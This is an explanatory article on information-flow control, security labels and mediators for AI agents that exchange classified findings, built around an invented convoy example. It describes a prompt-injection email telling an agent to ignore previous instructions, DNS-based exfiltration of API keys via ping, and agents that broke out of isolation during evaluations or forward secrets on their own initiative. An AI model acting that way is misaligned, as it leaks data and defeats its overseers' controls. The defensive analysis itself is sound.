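# Information-flow control, data labels and cross-domain guards for AI agent messaging

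## What it means to control where an agent's messages go

Information-flow control is a branch of computer security that governs where data may go after a person or program has read it. Its rules also cover anything derived from the data, such as a summary or an inference. People in military computing have worked on the problem since at least the early 1970s, when planners wanted to run secret and less secret work on the same machines. An agent here is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that its outputs can cause actions and send messages. AI agents have revived the problem because they read a great deal, draw conclusions from it and pass them on to people, tools and other agents, often without being asked.

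We will use one invented example throughout. An analysis agent works on a network that carries material classified up to SECRET. It reads two SECRET reports and an unclassified port schedule that anyone may see. Report 1 is open to readers from the US, the UK and Australia, and report 2 only to readers from the US and the UK. By combining the three documents, the agent infers that the convoy sails on Tuesday, which is not stated in any of them. This information would be useful to a UK agent and an Australian agent, both on SECRET networks, and to a logistics agent on an unclassified network. The problem is to decide which of these agents the analysis agent may tell, and to make sure it tells no one else.

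### Why access control does not settle it

Access control usually protects a file with a list of who may open it. In the convoy case, it stops the Australian agent from opening report 2. But the analysis agent is on the lists for all three reports, and its message to the Australian agent is new text that has no list. Australia now holds information based on report 2, even though no agent opened a file it shouldn't have.

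In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) criticized the systems of the time for controlling immediate access to objects while ignoring the paths along which information could then move. A military system has to stop a user from reading a file above his clearance and from getting its contents through colleagues who are allowed to read it. Denning also cited a result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman that shows a theoretical limit of access control. If a system keeps its rules as a table of who may do what to which object, no general procedure can decide whether a given right will ever leak to a given program. Denning's remedy was to separate the right to access information from the right to disseminate it, and the convoy question concerns only dissemination.

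### Labels, lattices and joins

In Denning's model every object, such as a file, a variable or a user, has a security class. A security class is now commonly called a label, a tag on data that shows how secret it is, who may read it, or how far to trust it. The labels are ordered, and in recent papers A ⊑ B means that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. For example, UNCLASSIFIED ⊑ SECRET, so unclassified text may go into a SECRET file, but secret text may not go into an UNCLASSIFIED file.

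Denning derived the shape of this ordering from the demand that it should not contradict itself. It must be transitive, for instance. If data could move from A to B and from B to C, but not from A to C, anyone could defeat the ban by stopping at B on the way. Any two labels must also have a join, written ⊔, which is the least label at least as restrictive as both. *Filament* (2026), a paper on information-flow control for the programming language Rust, has the same definition from the other end: the most permissive label that is at least as restrictive as both. An ordering of this kind is a lattice. (Strictly, a lattice also needs a greatest lower bound for every pair, which matters little here.)

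The rule for derived data follows. A value computed from sources a₁ to aₙ takes the label a₁ ⊔ … ⊔ aₙ, and it may flow to a destination b only if

a₁ ⊔ … ⊔ aₙ ⊑ b.

Denning's join does not depend on which function combined the sources. This makes it convenient for language models, because nobody can write down the function a model uses to derive a sailing date from two reports and a port schedule.

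*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses the set of permitted readers as a label. The join of two such labels is the intersection of the sets. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read anything derived from both. A smaller set is more restrictive, so it sits higher in the ordering.

A label for the convoy needs both a secrecy level and a reader set. Denning had already described such a combination in ADEPT, a time-sharing system that paired levels with categories for particular projects and areas. Taking the join of each part separately gives the last row of the table.

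| Item | Level | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | SECRET | US, UK, Australia |
| Report 2 | SECRET | US, UK |
| Port schedule | UNCLASSIFIED | anyone |
| "The convoy sails on Tuesday" | SECRET | US, UK |

Costa and colleagues allow a message through a channel only if every reader of that channel is permitted to read the message. The UK agent meets both the secrecy level and the nationality requirement. The Australian agent's network has a high enough secrecy level, but Australia is not one of the permitted countries. The logistics agent's level is too low, regardless of who runs it. A group chat with British and Australian members is also blocked, because the Australian members are not permitted readers. The analysis agent may send the message to the UK agent but not to the other two, unless someone with the authority to do so deliberately lowers the message's label, which is called declassification.

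People who handle classified paper already do something similar by hand. Under the US intelligence community's marking manual, released in 2021 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), writers mark each paragraph and then "roll up" the marks into a page banner, which takes the highest level and the most restrictive controls. The marking REL TO lists the countries that may receive the text. A marking guide from the US Defense Security Service (DSS) allows this marking only after a decision to disclose the information to a foreign recipient. If two paragraphs have REL TO lists with no country in common, the banner becomes NOFORN, which bars foreign release.

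The order in which an agent reads data affects where it may send messages. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes an agent whose context, the text the model has in front of it, has its own label, which changes whenever the agent reads labelled data. Suppose the analysis agent starts with report 1 and the port schedule. Its context is then SECRET with all three countries as readers, and it may write to the Australian agent. After it opens report 2, it may no longer do so, even about matters that report 2 doesn't cover. Costa and colleagues accept that their basic design blocks some messages unnecessarily. They give a model's response the labels of everything in its input because they lack a precise way to trace influence through a language model.

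The join can also set a label too low, which is the more worrying error for conclusions. According to ODNI's manual, items that are unclassified individually may become classified together if the combination reveals a relationship that no single item does. If all three of the convoy sources were unclassified, the join would be UNCLASSIFIED and the sailing date could go to anyone. Under Denning's axioms, if A may flow to C and B may flow to C, then A ⊔ B may flow to C, so a lattice cannot by itself give a recipient each part and withhold the combination. Someone has to notice that the combination is more sensitive and raise its label, a task the manual leaves to a human classifier. An analysis agent will encounter this case often because its purpose is to combine sources.

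### Seven channels out of an agent

A data label is only useful where something checks it, and data can leave an agent by more routes than its reply to the user. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks in multi-agent systems, lists seven routes.

| Channel | What passes through it | In the convoy case |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | The answer to the user | A briefing gives the sailing day |
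| Inter-agent message | Requests and reports between agents | The analysis agent writes to the Australian agent |
| Tool arguments | What the agent hands to a tool | It asks an outside weather service for Tuesday's forecast at the port |
| Tool results | What the tool hands back | A route planner returns a chart for Tuesday that other agents can open |
| Shared memory | Notes that several agents can read | "Convoy: Tuesday" goes into a common store |
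| Logs | Telemetry, execution records, visible reasoning | The agent's reasoning lands in a log that a contractor maintains |
| Artefacts | Files and stored records | A berth plan shows the convoy's places empty from Tuesday |

El Yagoubi and colleagues found that commercial and open-source defences mostly guard the system's outer boundary, and almost none cover messages between agents or shared memory. In one healthcare workflow they audited, a scheduling agent gave the user an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing, but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent. Across their benchmark, the leak rate was 68.8% for messages between agents and 27.2% for final outputs.

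Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, adopt the same seven channels and observe that only inter-agent messages and reads of shared memory have an identifiable recipient in the record of a run. A tool call or a log entry exposes the information without recording who will see it, so there is no recipient to compare with the reader set. An administrator would have to decide in advance who counts as a reader of the weather service or the log.

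### Six ways a finding can travel

Controlling where a finding goes depends on both the channel and the form in which the agent sends it. A control that catches one form may miss another.

The simplest form is copied text. The analysis agent pastes a line of report 2 into a message, and a filter that searches for strings from report 2 will find it. Ogundoyin and Ikram point out that this kind of pattern matching misses paraphrased disclosures, and that agents routinely paraphrase because they describe a task in their own words when they delegate it. A second language model that compares meanings can catch some of these disclosures.

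A bare conclusion is even harder for a content filter to catch. "The convoy sails on Tuesday" doesn't paraphrase anything in report 2, so even a perfect paraphrase detector would miss it. The label still applies, because it depends on what the agent had read, not on what the sentence resembles. This is the main reason to prefer labels to content filters for this problem.

The finding may also reach an unauthorised agent through a permitted one. The analysis agent is allowed to tell the UK agent, which then tells the Australian one. Ogundoyin and Ikram build their study on this pattern, in which an authorised agent forwards a value to an unauthorised one during routine coordination, with no attacker and no malicious prompt. Denning's transitivity guarantees safety over any number of steps if each step is checked, so checking only the first message is not enough. The UK agent also cannot apply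 the right label if the label did not arrive with the message.

A finding can leak without any message that mentions it. Denning's example is the one-line program `if a = 0 then b := 0`. If b starts at a value other than zero, anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even when the assignment never ran. Denning called this an implicit flow, in contrast to an explicit flow, where data is copied or computed into an output. Similarly, if the analysis agent orders harbour tugs only in weeks when a convoy sails, anyone who can see the orders can tell which weeks have a convoy and which don't. Costa and colleagues concede that an observer who sees the sequence of an agent's tool calls can infer something from it, and that their guarantee does not cover this. The timing of messages can also carry information. This is a covert channel, a path that carries information although nobody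 designed it to, and Denning's model does not cover such channels.

Finally, data can leave by a path that nobody checks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes a case in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it ran ping without asking. To ping a named machine, a computer first looks up the name on the network. An attacker's instructions made the agent read secrets such as API keys and put them into the name, and the lookup delivered them to the attacker's server. The equivalent in the convoy case would be a mediator that inspects every message to the logistics agent while both agents can write to the same printer queue.

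### Three kinds of sender

An agent may over-share by mistake. It might include the sailing date in a routine status report because the date seemed relevant, much as the scheduling agent attached the whole medical record. El Yagoubi and colleagues treat this as their baseline, where there is no adversary and default settings and over-helpful models cause the leak.

An outsider may have hijacked the agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in data that the agent reads. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails on a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains instructions to ignore previous instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an attacker's address. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text in one stream and may follow either. Someone who could edit the port schedule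 could hijack the analysis agent in the same way.

The agent may also forward the conclusion on its own initiative, without hidden instructions or a mistake. It may send the date as a step in its plan, perhaps because an Australian escort ship would be safer knowing it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows for this under misaligned objectives. The paper also cites the incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal evaluations, bypassed their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That was a break-in rather than a leaked conclusion, but it makes the risk of an agent working against its own confinement hard to dismiss as hypothetical.

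Comparing the label with the recipient gives the same answer for all three senders, which is the main attraction of this check. Defences aimed at injection do not treat the senders alike. One rule that Costa and colleagues propose blocks consequential actions whenever untrusted data has influenced them. It would stop the hijacked agent but not the other two, since all three convoy documents may be trustworthy. The senders also differ in how hard they are likely to try to get around a control. An agent that over-shares will mostly use plain words on an ordinary channel. A hijacked agent takes whatever route the attacker has thought of, and an agent acting on its own plan can look for a route itself.

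### The mediator

A component called the mediator must compare each message's label with its recipient before the message is sent. It is modelled on the reference monitor, which checks every reference that any program makes to any other program, file or device against a list of what the user may do. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended the reference monitor to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel was most concerned about a malicious user with legitimate access, who could write programs to subvert the operating system from inside.

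Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter it can switch it off. The system must always invoke it, because any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise no one can know that it works in every case. Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. Most of it ran with the memory checks suspended, and if the operating system itself were treated as the monitor, it would contain between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

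An instruction in the agent's prompt not to tell the Australians fails all three requirements. Text that the model reads can override it, the model may not apply it to every message, and nobody can test a language model exhaustively. El Yagoubi and colleagues report that agents often disregard such instructions when they coordinate with each other. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as an operating system treats an ordinary program, as something that may request an action but never authorise it. The mediator can be several pieces, such as a gateway for tool calls and a proxy for outgoing network traffic, provided that together they cover every action. A second language model as mediator would at least sit outside the first, but it is hard to see how it could meet the third requirement. Code that compares two labels is easier to test because it is only a few lines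 long.

Anderson's monitor alone would not have kept the convoy's date from Australia. It checks an access list, and the analysis agent was allowed to open everything it opened and to write to a colleague. The mediator also needs Denning's labels, and it depends on their being correct. If a clerk has added Australia to report 2 by mistake, the mediator will enforce the mistaken label. Anderson also assumed that the system could identify all its users at all times and that someone else was protecting the lines between them. These are large assumptions for agents on networks with different owners, because the check on a message to the UK agent is no more reliable than the evidence that the UK agent is the one receiving it.

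## Multilevel security: levels, compartments and the ban on writing down

The best-known rule for a mediator to enforce on classified material is the Bell–LaPadula model. D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a non-profit research corporation, developed it in a series of reports between 1973 and 1976, as part of the same US Air Force effort that produced Anderson's study. The model was meant to make multilevel systems safe. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* describes these as systems in which some information may have a classification higher than the clearance of some users.

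### No reading up

The model divides a computer system into subjects and objects. A subject is a running program that acts for a user, and an object is something a subject can use, such as a file or a printer. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) gives every subject and object a classification and a set of need-to-know categories, now better known as compartments. A compartment often stands for a project, so someone with a SECRET clearance is not allowed to read a SECRET file from a project they don't work on.

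A label is therefore a pair (c, K) of a classification and a set of compartments, and the test for comparing two labels is dominance:

(c₁, K₁) dominates (c₂, K₂) if c₁ ≥ c₂ and K₁ ⊇ K₂.

Under the simple security property, or "no reading up", a subject may read an object only if the subject's label dominates the object's. Sometimes neither label dominates the other. For example, a subject cleared for SECRET with only compartment A cannot read a SECRET file in compartment B, and a subject with only compartment B cannot read a SECRET file in compartment A.

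The reader sets in the convoy example fit this scheme only if the compartments stand for exclusions, because adding a compartment makes a label more restrictive, while adding a reader makes it less so. For example, American and British subjects would hold a compartment called NO-AUS, and Australian subjects would not.

| Subject or object | Classification | Compartments |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis agent | SECRET | NO-AUS |
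| UK agent | SECRET | NO-AUS |
| Australian agent | SECRET | none |
| Logistics agent | UNCLASSIFIED | none |
| Report 1 | SECRET | none |
| Report 2 | SECRET | NO-AUS |
| Port schedule | UNCLASSIFIED | none |

The analysis agent may read all three documents. The Australian agent may read report 1 and the port schedule, and the logistics agent may read only the schedule.

Bell and LaPadula proved the Basic Security Theorem about this rule. If a system starts in a state where every access in progress passes the dominance test, its labels never change, and it grants only new accesses that pass the test, then every later state is secure. The proof is a short induction. Old accesses still pass because the labels are fixed, and new ones have just been tested.

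The theorem holds for any kind of access because the test does not distinguish reading from writing. This leaves a security gap, described near the end of the same report. A subject allowed to append to a file could add information classified higher than the file, and a less cleared subject could then read it.

### No writing down

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) argues for closing this hole. If a subject can write to one object while it has a more highly classified object open, it might put information from the higher object into the lower one. The lower object's recorded level would then be wrong, and the system would have lost control of the information. The system must therefore forbid this combination of accesses in advance, without checking whether the subject has copied anything.

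The resulting rule is the star property, or "no writing down". Bell stated it using a subject's current level, which may be lower than its clearance but never higher:

- To read an object, the subject's current level must dominate the object's level.
- To append to an object without reading it, the object's level must dominate the subject's current level.
- To write to an object, which in Bell's terms includes reading it, the two levels must be equal.

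A message can be treated as an append to the recipient's mailbox. To read report 2, the analysis agent needs a current level of SECRET with NO-AUS. The UK agent's mailbox has the same label, so the analysis agent may write to it. It could also write to a TOP SECRET mailbox with NO-AUS, although it could not read that mailbox or receive a reply at that level. It may not write to the Australian mailbox, which lacks NO-AUS, or to the logistics mailbox, which lacks both SECRET and NO-AUS.

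None of these checks depends on the message's content, so the result is the same for the sailing date, a paraphrase of report 2 and a harmless note thanking the Australians for a weather forecast.

File names need the same care as messages. Bell gave the example of a file whose name is itself classified SECRET. If the directory that lists the file is unclassified, anyone who can read the directory learns the name. An agent would cause the same leak by saving its findings as "convoy-sails-Tuesday" in a shared folder, even if nobody else could open the file. Bell's solution was to classify the directory as well, so that the system can stop uncleared users from reading the list. A separate rule requires that levels never fall along a path away from the root of the file system, because uncleared users could not reach an unclassified file through a SECRET directory.

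The rule has begun to appear in software for AI assistants. *enclawed* (2026), a framework for hardening single-user assistant gateways, adopts Bell–LaPadula as its main access rule because disclosure is the greatest risk in its intended deployments. It rejects role-based access control because a role such as "accountant" does not indicate how sensitive a file is. It also requires that the host impose the policy and that users and add-on modules be unable to reconfigure it, since Bell–LaPadula would offer little protection if an agent could edit its own settings.

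### Biba's reverse rule

Bell–LaPadula protects only secrecy, so it lets an unclassified subject append nonsense to a SECRET file. In the mid-1970s, Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed the two rules to protect integrity, meaning how far a system can trust its data. Under his strict policy, a subject may not read data of lower integrity than its own or write to data of higher integrity.

In the convoy case, the port schedule might come from a public website that outsiders can edit. The strict policy would bar a high-integrity agent from reading it. A less strict version lets the agent read the schedule but lowers the agent's integrity to match, and the agent may then no longer order tugs or change the sailing plan. This protects against prompt injection because the restriction applies whether or not the schedule contains hidden instructions. The rule from Costa and colleagues follows the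 same logic by blocking consequential actions once untrusted data has influenced them.

*LLM Censorship* (2023) applies a scheme of this kind to users, models and tools. A tool may read only objects at its own level or higher. Many models and tools start at the lowest level and take on the level of whoever first prompts them. The paper shows that one of its conditions is equivalent to Biba's invocation property, which prevents a subject from calling on a higher-integrity subject to do what it could not do itself. Without this property, an agent could easily get around its own restrictions by asking a more trusted agent for help.

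When an agent reads widely under the two models, sensitive documents raise its secrecy label and dubious ones lower its integrity label. Eventually, it is allowed to inform few other agents and take few actions.

### The high-water mark

A system can fix a subject's current level when the subject starts, or let it float. A floating level starts at the bottom, rises to the join of the labels on everything the subject reads, and never falls. This approach is called the high-water mark.

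A floating label requires the running job to have a label separate from its user's. ADEPT-50, the time-sharing system that Denning cited, already allowed this. Weissman's *Security Controls in the ADEPT-50 Time-Sharing System* gives each user, terminal, job and file a security profile, whose parts correspond to classification, compartments and need-to-know.

Suppose that the analysis agent is American and also holds a compartment NO-UK, which British subjects lack. Its label might develop like this over two days:

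| Step | Label afterwards | May still write to |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with an empty context | UNCLASSIFIED | UK, Australian and logistics agents |
| Reads the port schedule | UNCLASSIFIED | UK, Australian and logistics agents |
| Reads report 1 | SECRET | UK and Australian agents |
| Reads report 2 | SECRET, NO-AUS | UK agent |
| Reads a US-only note on fuel | SECRET, NO-AUS, NO-UK | none of the three |
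| Next day, wants to ask about the port's opening hours | SECRET, NO-AUS, NO-UK | none of the three |

The agent cannot ask about opening hours because the fuel note is still in its memory, even though the question has nothing to do with the note.

Suppose each document an agent reads has an independent 5% chance of carrying a restriction that a given recipient doesn't satisfy. After n documents, the chance that the agent may still write to that recipient is 0.95ⁿ, which is 36% after 20 documents, 8% after 50 and 0.6% after 100. An analysis agent can read 100 documents in an afternoon. These figures are only illustrative, because restrictions on real documents tend to cluster.

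Lowering an agent's current level when it has finished with a document would let it write to more recipients, but it could leak what it had read. Bell's rule for changing a subject's level checks that the new level is compatible with the objects the subject has open and that the subject's clearance dominates the new level. The analysis agent could therefore close report 2, drop NO-AUS and write to the Australian agent. The sailing date would still be in its context, and the message could include it.

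McLean identified this weakness in *Reasoning About Security Models* (1987). He argued that if processes have no memory, the star property is stricter than it needs to be, because a process that has closed the high file has nothing left to leak. If they do have memory, letting them lower their level freely is dangerous. He could make sense of the property only by assuming that a process remembers things until its current level changes and then forgets them.

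A conventional program might come close to this if the operating system wiped its working memory. An agent has to lose much more, including its context, notes, summaries of earlier sessions and cached tool results. In practice, lowering an agent's level means ending it and starting a new one that receives only material at the lower level. Persistent memory can survive if each entry keeps its own label and the new agent can retrieve only the entries that its own label dominates. The new agent can then write to the Australians, but without access to the convoy's sailing time.

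### Trusted subjects

Some programs have to write down, which the star property forbids. A print service that reads SECRET jobs must also notify an unclassified user when the printer is busy. An officer who has approved a cleaned-up version of a report needs a program to move that version from a SECRET directory to a lower one.

Bell dealt with this by dropping the assumption that no program can be trusted. He applied the star property only to subjects that might mix information from different levels and exempted the rest, which are known as trusted subjects. A subject may be exempt only after someone has demonstrated that it will not cause the kind of compromise the star property prevents. Bell's later paper, *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security* (1988), traces trusted subjects to the difficulties of an early secure UNIX prototype at MITRE, where the original star property had proved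 too simple for a working system.

Nobody knows how to demonstrate that a language model will never mix levels, so the analysis agent is a poor candidate for a trusted subject, even though that status would let it judge for itself which messages are harmless. A small program that releases one kind of information in a fixed form, such as "berth needed: yes or no", is a much better candidate. Someone still has to decide that the answer is safe to release, because the program can only carry out that decision.

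### The System Z dispute

The two rules offer no protection if anyone can change the labels. McLean made this point with an imaginary computer called System Z, which starts in a secure state. Its only operation, whenever a subject requests any kind of access to any object, is to lower every subject and object to the lowest level, record the permission and grant the request. Everyone can then read everything, yet every state satisfies the Bell–LaPadula definition of security because nobody can read up or write down when everything has the same label.

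In *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, McLean argued that one can prove the theorem for models that are obviously insecure. He later concluded that a definition of security must restrict the steps between states as well as the states themselves. He tried to repair Bell and LaPadula's model by adding conditions on each step, but admitted that his version was still too permissive about changing levels. It would let an object's level drop as long as nobody had the object open.

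Bell replied that McLean had mistaken a tool for a complete definition. He compared the model to Newton's theory of gravitation, which describes planets well but leaves out nuclear forces. Bell–LaPadula covered reading up, writing down and a check against a table of permissions, and was never presented as covering everything people mean by security. A designer who objects to System Z can add a principle called tranquility, which in its strong form forbids label changes and in its weak form allows them only when a subject with the authority to change labels requests it.

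Bell also argued that mass downgrading can be legitimate. His example was a computer that forward observers carry on a battlefield. If the enemy is about to overrun them, the computer overwrites every file and then regrades the empty files to UNCLASSIFIED. At the model's level of detail, this looks the same as System Z, because an overwrite is another write.

Bell could point out that the 1973 report included tranquility. McLean was working from the 1976 version, and had noted that it omitted tranquility and that one of its rules violated it. Even the 1973 report contains a revised theorem that allows a system to lower an object's classification without counting this as a compromise. So McLean was right that the two rules are not enough, but a designer can add what is missing, as Bell said.

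An agent must not be able to change labels. If the analysis agent has a tool for editing them, it can remove NO-AUS from report 2, open the report again in a fresh session and send the sailing date to Australia without breaking either rule. Weak tranquility would not help if the agent counted as authorised to change labels, particularly if an attacker had hijacked it.

### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, defines security by what users can observe rather than by which files they open. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, one domain does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees.

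The formal version treats the system as a machine that receives commands from users. Let w be a sequence of commands, each marked with the user who issued it. Let purge_G(w) be the same sequence after deleting every command from a group of users G. Let out(w, u, c) be what user u sees on issuing command c after the machine has processed w. Then G does not interfere with another group G′ if

out(w, u, c) = out(purge_G(w), u, c)

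for every sequence w, every user u in G′ and every command c. In other words, the users in G′ see exactly what they would have seen if the users in G had never touched the machine.

Suppose the analysis agent and the logistics agent share a service for booking berths. The analysis agent, acting on its conclusion, reserves berth 4 for Tuesday. The logistics agent then requests the same booking and gets the reply "unavailable". If we delete the analysis agent's command and run the sequence again, the reply is "confirmed". The two outputs differ, so the system fails the test.

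The file rules could easily allow this. The logistics agent hasn't opened a SECRET file, and the analysis agent hasn't sent it a message. If the booking service is a trusted subject, its replies are exempt from the star property. The service still violates noninterference, because a user with a lower clearance can see a difference that depends on a SECRET action. To satisfy noninterference, the service would have to answer the logistics agent using only unclassified bookings. It would then sometimes confirm a berth that the convoy needs, and someone on the SECRET side would have to resolve the clash.

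Noninterference covers conclusions because it applies to information in any form. The sailing date could reach the logistics agent as a quotation, an inference, a refusal or an unusual order for tugs. If anything the SECRET side does changes the agent's view, the system violates noninterference. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture notes on the 1982 paper, distinguishes a model, which describes what a system does, from a policy, which defines what security requires of it. Noninterference is a policy, so a designer may satisfy it with labels, separate machines or any other mechanism.

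The definition has some awkward consequences for agents. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a test has to compare output probabilities rather than single outputs. Timing counts only if the definition of an output includes it. Every approved release of SECRET information also breaks the equation, because a release is meant to show the other side something new. Noninterference doesn't prevent an agent from drawing a sensitive conclusion entirely from unclassified sources, because no SECRET input is involved.

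### What label a trained model should carry

So far the agent's label has depended on what it read during its work. A model may also have learned restricted material in training, and this is a form of memory that a new session doesn't clear. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are data derived from the training documents. By Denning's rule they take the join of those documents' labels. Every answer depends on both the weights and the context, so

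label(answer) = label(weights) ⊔ label(context).

If a model were fine-tuned (trained further) on reports 1 and 2, all its answers would be labelled SECRET with NO-AUS, including answers about the port schedule.

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) arrives at the same rule for companies. Only users with access to every sensitive document used in fine-tuning may use the resulting model, so a single US-only document among 10,000 would make the whole model US-only. Conversely, a model for a particular group may be trained only on documents that the whole group can read. The paper proves that this prevents leaks of training data through the model, and proposes reading the permissions from the access lists that file systems already keep.

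Training a separate model for each set of permissions follows the rule, but it is expensive because ten compartments allow 1,024 combinations even within one classification. Each model also has less data to learn from. *DOMBA* (2024) reports experiments in which this limitation made models trained on one access level at a time substantially less useful.

DOMBA instead divides the access levels between two submodels and combines their predictions for each word, using an average that cannot rise far above the lower of the two probabilities. If only one submodel was trained on evidence for "Tuesday", the other gives the word a low probability and the combined model is unlikely to produce it. DOMBA puts levels that share sensitive information in the same partition, because otherwise both submodels might learn the same secret and the combined model could reveal it. This separation is difficult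 to achieve for conclusions drawn from evidence, because two collections of reports might have no secret in common and still each contain enough to infer the sailing date.

*SecureLLM* (2024) fine-tunes a model once for each silo of information, stores each set of weight changes separately, and adds only the sets that a user's permissions allow. Ten silos therefore need ten rounds of fine-tuning instead of a model for each of the 1,024 possible combinations. In one of the paper's examples, a user with access to silos A, B and C is writing to someone with access only to A and B, and sets up the model with only A and B so that it avoids topics from C. This is very close to the star property, since the recipient determines what the model may draw on. Getting the sets of weight changes to work together is hard. The paper tests this by having models write database queries that combine several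 silos, a task it describes as very difficult for language models. Inferring the convoy's date from separate reports is the same kind of problem.

A more ambitious idea is to train one model on everything and separate the permissions inside it. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adjusting the model's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes text, according to the user's permissions, without further training. This would take far less computing than running many models. But the restricted knowledge remains in the weights, and the barrier depends on the model's internal representations separating cleanly for every possible question. Bell and LaPadula wanted secure systems to "insist on absolute rather than probabilistic determinacy". Steering a model's activations can make leaks rarer but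 cannot guarantee that none occur, so a cautious security officer would still give the whole model the join of all its training labels.

It is therefore safer to keep restricted material out of the weights. An organisation can run a copy of a publicly trained model at each level and supply restricted documents through retrieval, where software searches an index and puts relevant passages in the model's context. The weights are then UNCLASSIFIED, and the answer takes its label from the passages. Ending the session clears the context, which is impossible with training. (Biba's model is less kind to this arrangement. Weights trained on the open web have low integrity, so an organisation that lets such a model take important actions has decided to trust it anyway.)

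The filter has to remove forbidden passages before the model sees them. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) bases access on roles combined with clearance levels, so that an "Operator" role, for example, becomes "Operator not classified", "Operator restricted" and so on. This adds the sensitivity information that enclawed found missing from ordinary roles. But a filter based on the requester's clearance prevents only reading up, not writing down. When the analysis agent is preparing a message for Australia, the search should use the Australian agent's label, and the agent should do the work in a fresh context.

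The search index needs a label too. Its entries are derived from the documents, so each entry takes its document's label and the whole index takes the join of those labels. If a single index covers every level, the search software reads SECRET entries and returns results to unclassified users, which makes it a trusted subject. The software may also fail the noninterference test. Many search engines rank results partly by how rare a word is across the whole collection, so adding a SECRET report about convoys could change the order in which an unclassified user sees public documents. A separate index for each level avoids this. The unclassified index then contains nothing from higher levels. The SECRET index can still include copies of the unclassified documents, because reading down is allowed.

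## Labels that travel with a message between machines and owners

Bell–LaPadula assumes that a single authority sets every label and that everyone accepts the result. That is reasonable inside one military computer, but much less so for the convoy if the reports come from different governments. If Australia supplied report 1 and the US supplied report 2, neither government would let the other decide who may read its report, or want a third party to be able to declassify both.

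*A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) describes a kind of label designed for owners who don't trust each other. The paper was written with downloaded programs in mind, but its reasoning applies well to agents. Never giving data to code you don't fully trust can prevent leaks in a small system, but in a large one you would also have to trust every program the data might reach next, and nobody can check them all.

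### A separate list for each owner

In the decentralised label model, a label is a set of policies, and each policy names an owner and the readers that owner permits. In the label {o₁: r₁, r₂; o₂: r₂, r₃}, owner o₁ permits r₁ and r₂, and owner o₂ permits r₂ and r₃. A reader must be on every owner's list, so only r₂ may read the data.

When a program combines data from several sources, the result keeps all of their policies. The table applies this rule to the convoy, and the last two rows show what happens if one owner changes its policy.

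| Data | Label | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | {Australia: US, UK, Australia} | US, UK, Australia |
| Report 2 | {US: US, UK} | US, UK |
| Port schedule | { } | anyone |
| Sailing date | {Australia: US, UK, Australia; US: US, UK} | US, UK |
| Sailing date, after the US adds Australia to its list | {Australia: US, UK, Australia; US: US, UK, Australia} | US, UK, Australia |
| Sailing date, if Australia removes its own policy instead | {US: US, UK} | US, UK |

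The sailing date starts with the same readers as under the plain reader set {US, UK}, but that set doesn't record whose decision excluded Australia. The label with owners does, so the system can determine that the US has to agree before Australia may read the date, and that Australia can't gain access by giving up its own policy.

Myers and Liskov, in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, a longer paper from 2000, state the rule for declassification formally. Leaving aside owners who can act for each other, L₁ ⊑ L₂ holds if every policy in L₁ has a counterpart in L₂ with the same owner and no extra readers. Let L_A be a label that gives an empty reader list to each owner whose authority a program has. The program may then change L₁ to L₂ if

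L₁ ⊑ L₂ ⊔ L_A.

For a program with US authority, L_A is {US: }. The US policy on the sailing date always passes the test, because the US reader list in L_A is empty and so allows no extra readers. The Australian policy has no counterpart in L_A, so it must have one in L₂. The program can therefore add Australia to the US reader list, but it cannot add New Zealand to the Australian list.

Sometimes nobody is allowed to read a result until an owner removes a policy from its label. In the 2000 paper's main example, Bob prepares his taxes with a program called WebTax, which uses a secret database owned by its supplier, Preparer. Bob's data has the label {Bob: Bob} and the database has {Preparer: Preparer}. The finished form carries both policies, so even Bob can't read it. A small routine with Preparer's authority then removes Preparer's policy and releases the form to Bob. The rest of WebTax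 lacks that authority, so a bug there can't leak the database. Bob might still learn something about the database by requesting many forms and comparing them. Myers and Liskov suggest that Preparer could charge more for each form than the information it reveals is worth.

In the basic model, one party can give another either all of its powers or none. If the US gave the analysis agent all its powers, the agent could read American reports and also add readers to them. The paper describes an extension that separates the right to read on someone's behalf from the right to declassify, and the analysis agent should get only the right to read.

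Myers and Liskov enforced their labels through Jif, an extension of Java. A compiler checks the labels on a program's variables before the program runs, which adds no run-time overhead. This doesn't work inside a language model, because a model has no variables called "report 2" or "sailing date" for a compiler to check. For agents, it is more practical to put a label on the whole running program and control what it can send.

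### Operating systems that confine untrusted programs

The research operating systems Asbestos (2005), HiStar (2006) and Flume (2007) let an ordinary program create its own secrecy categories. In older military systems, only a security administrator could create them. The program that creates a category also decides which other programs may remove it from data.

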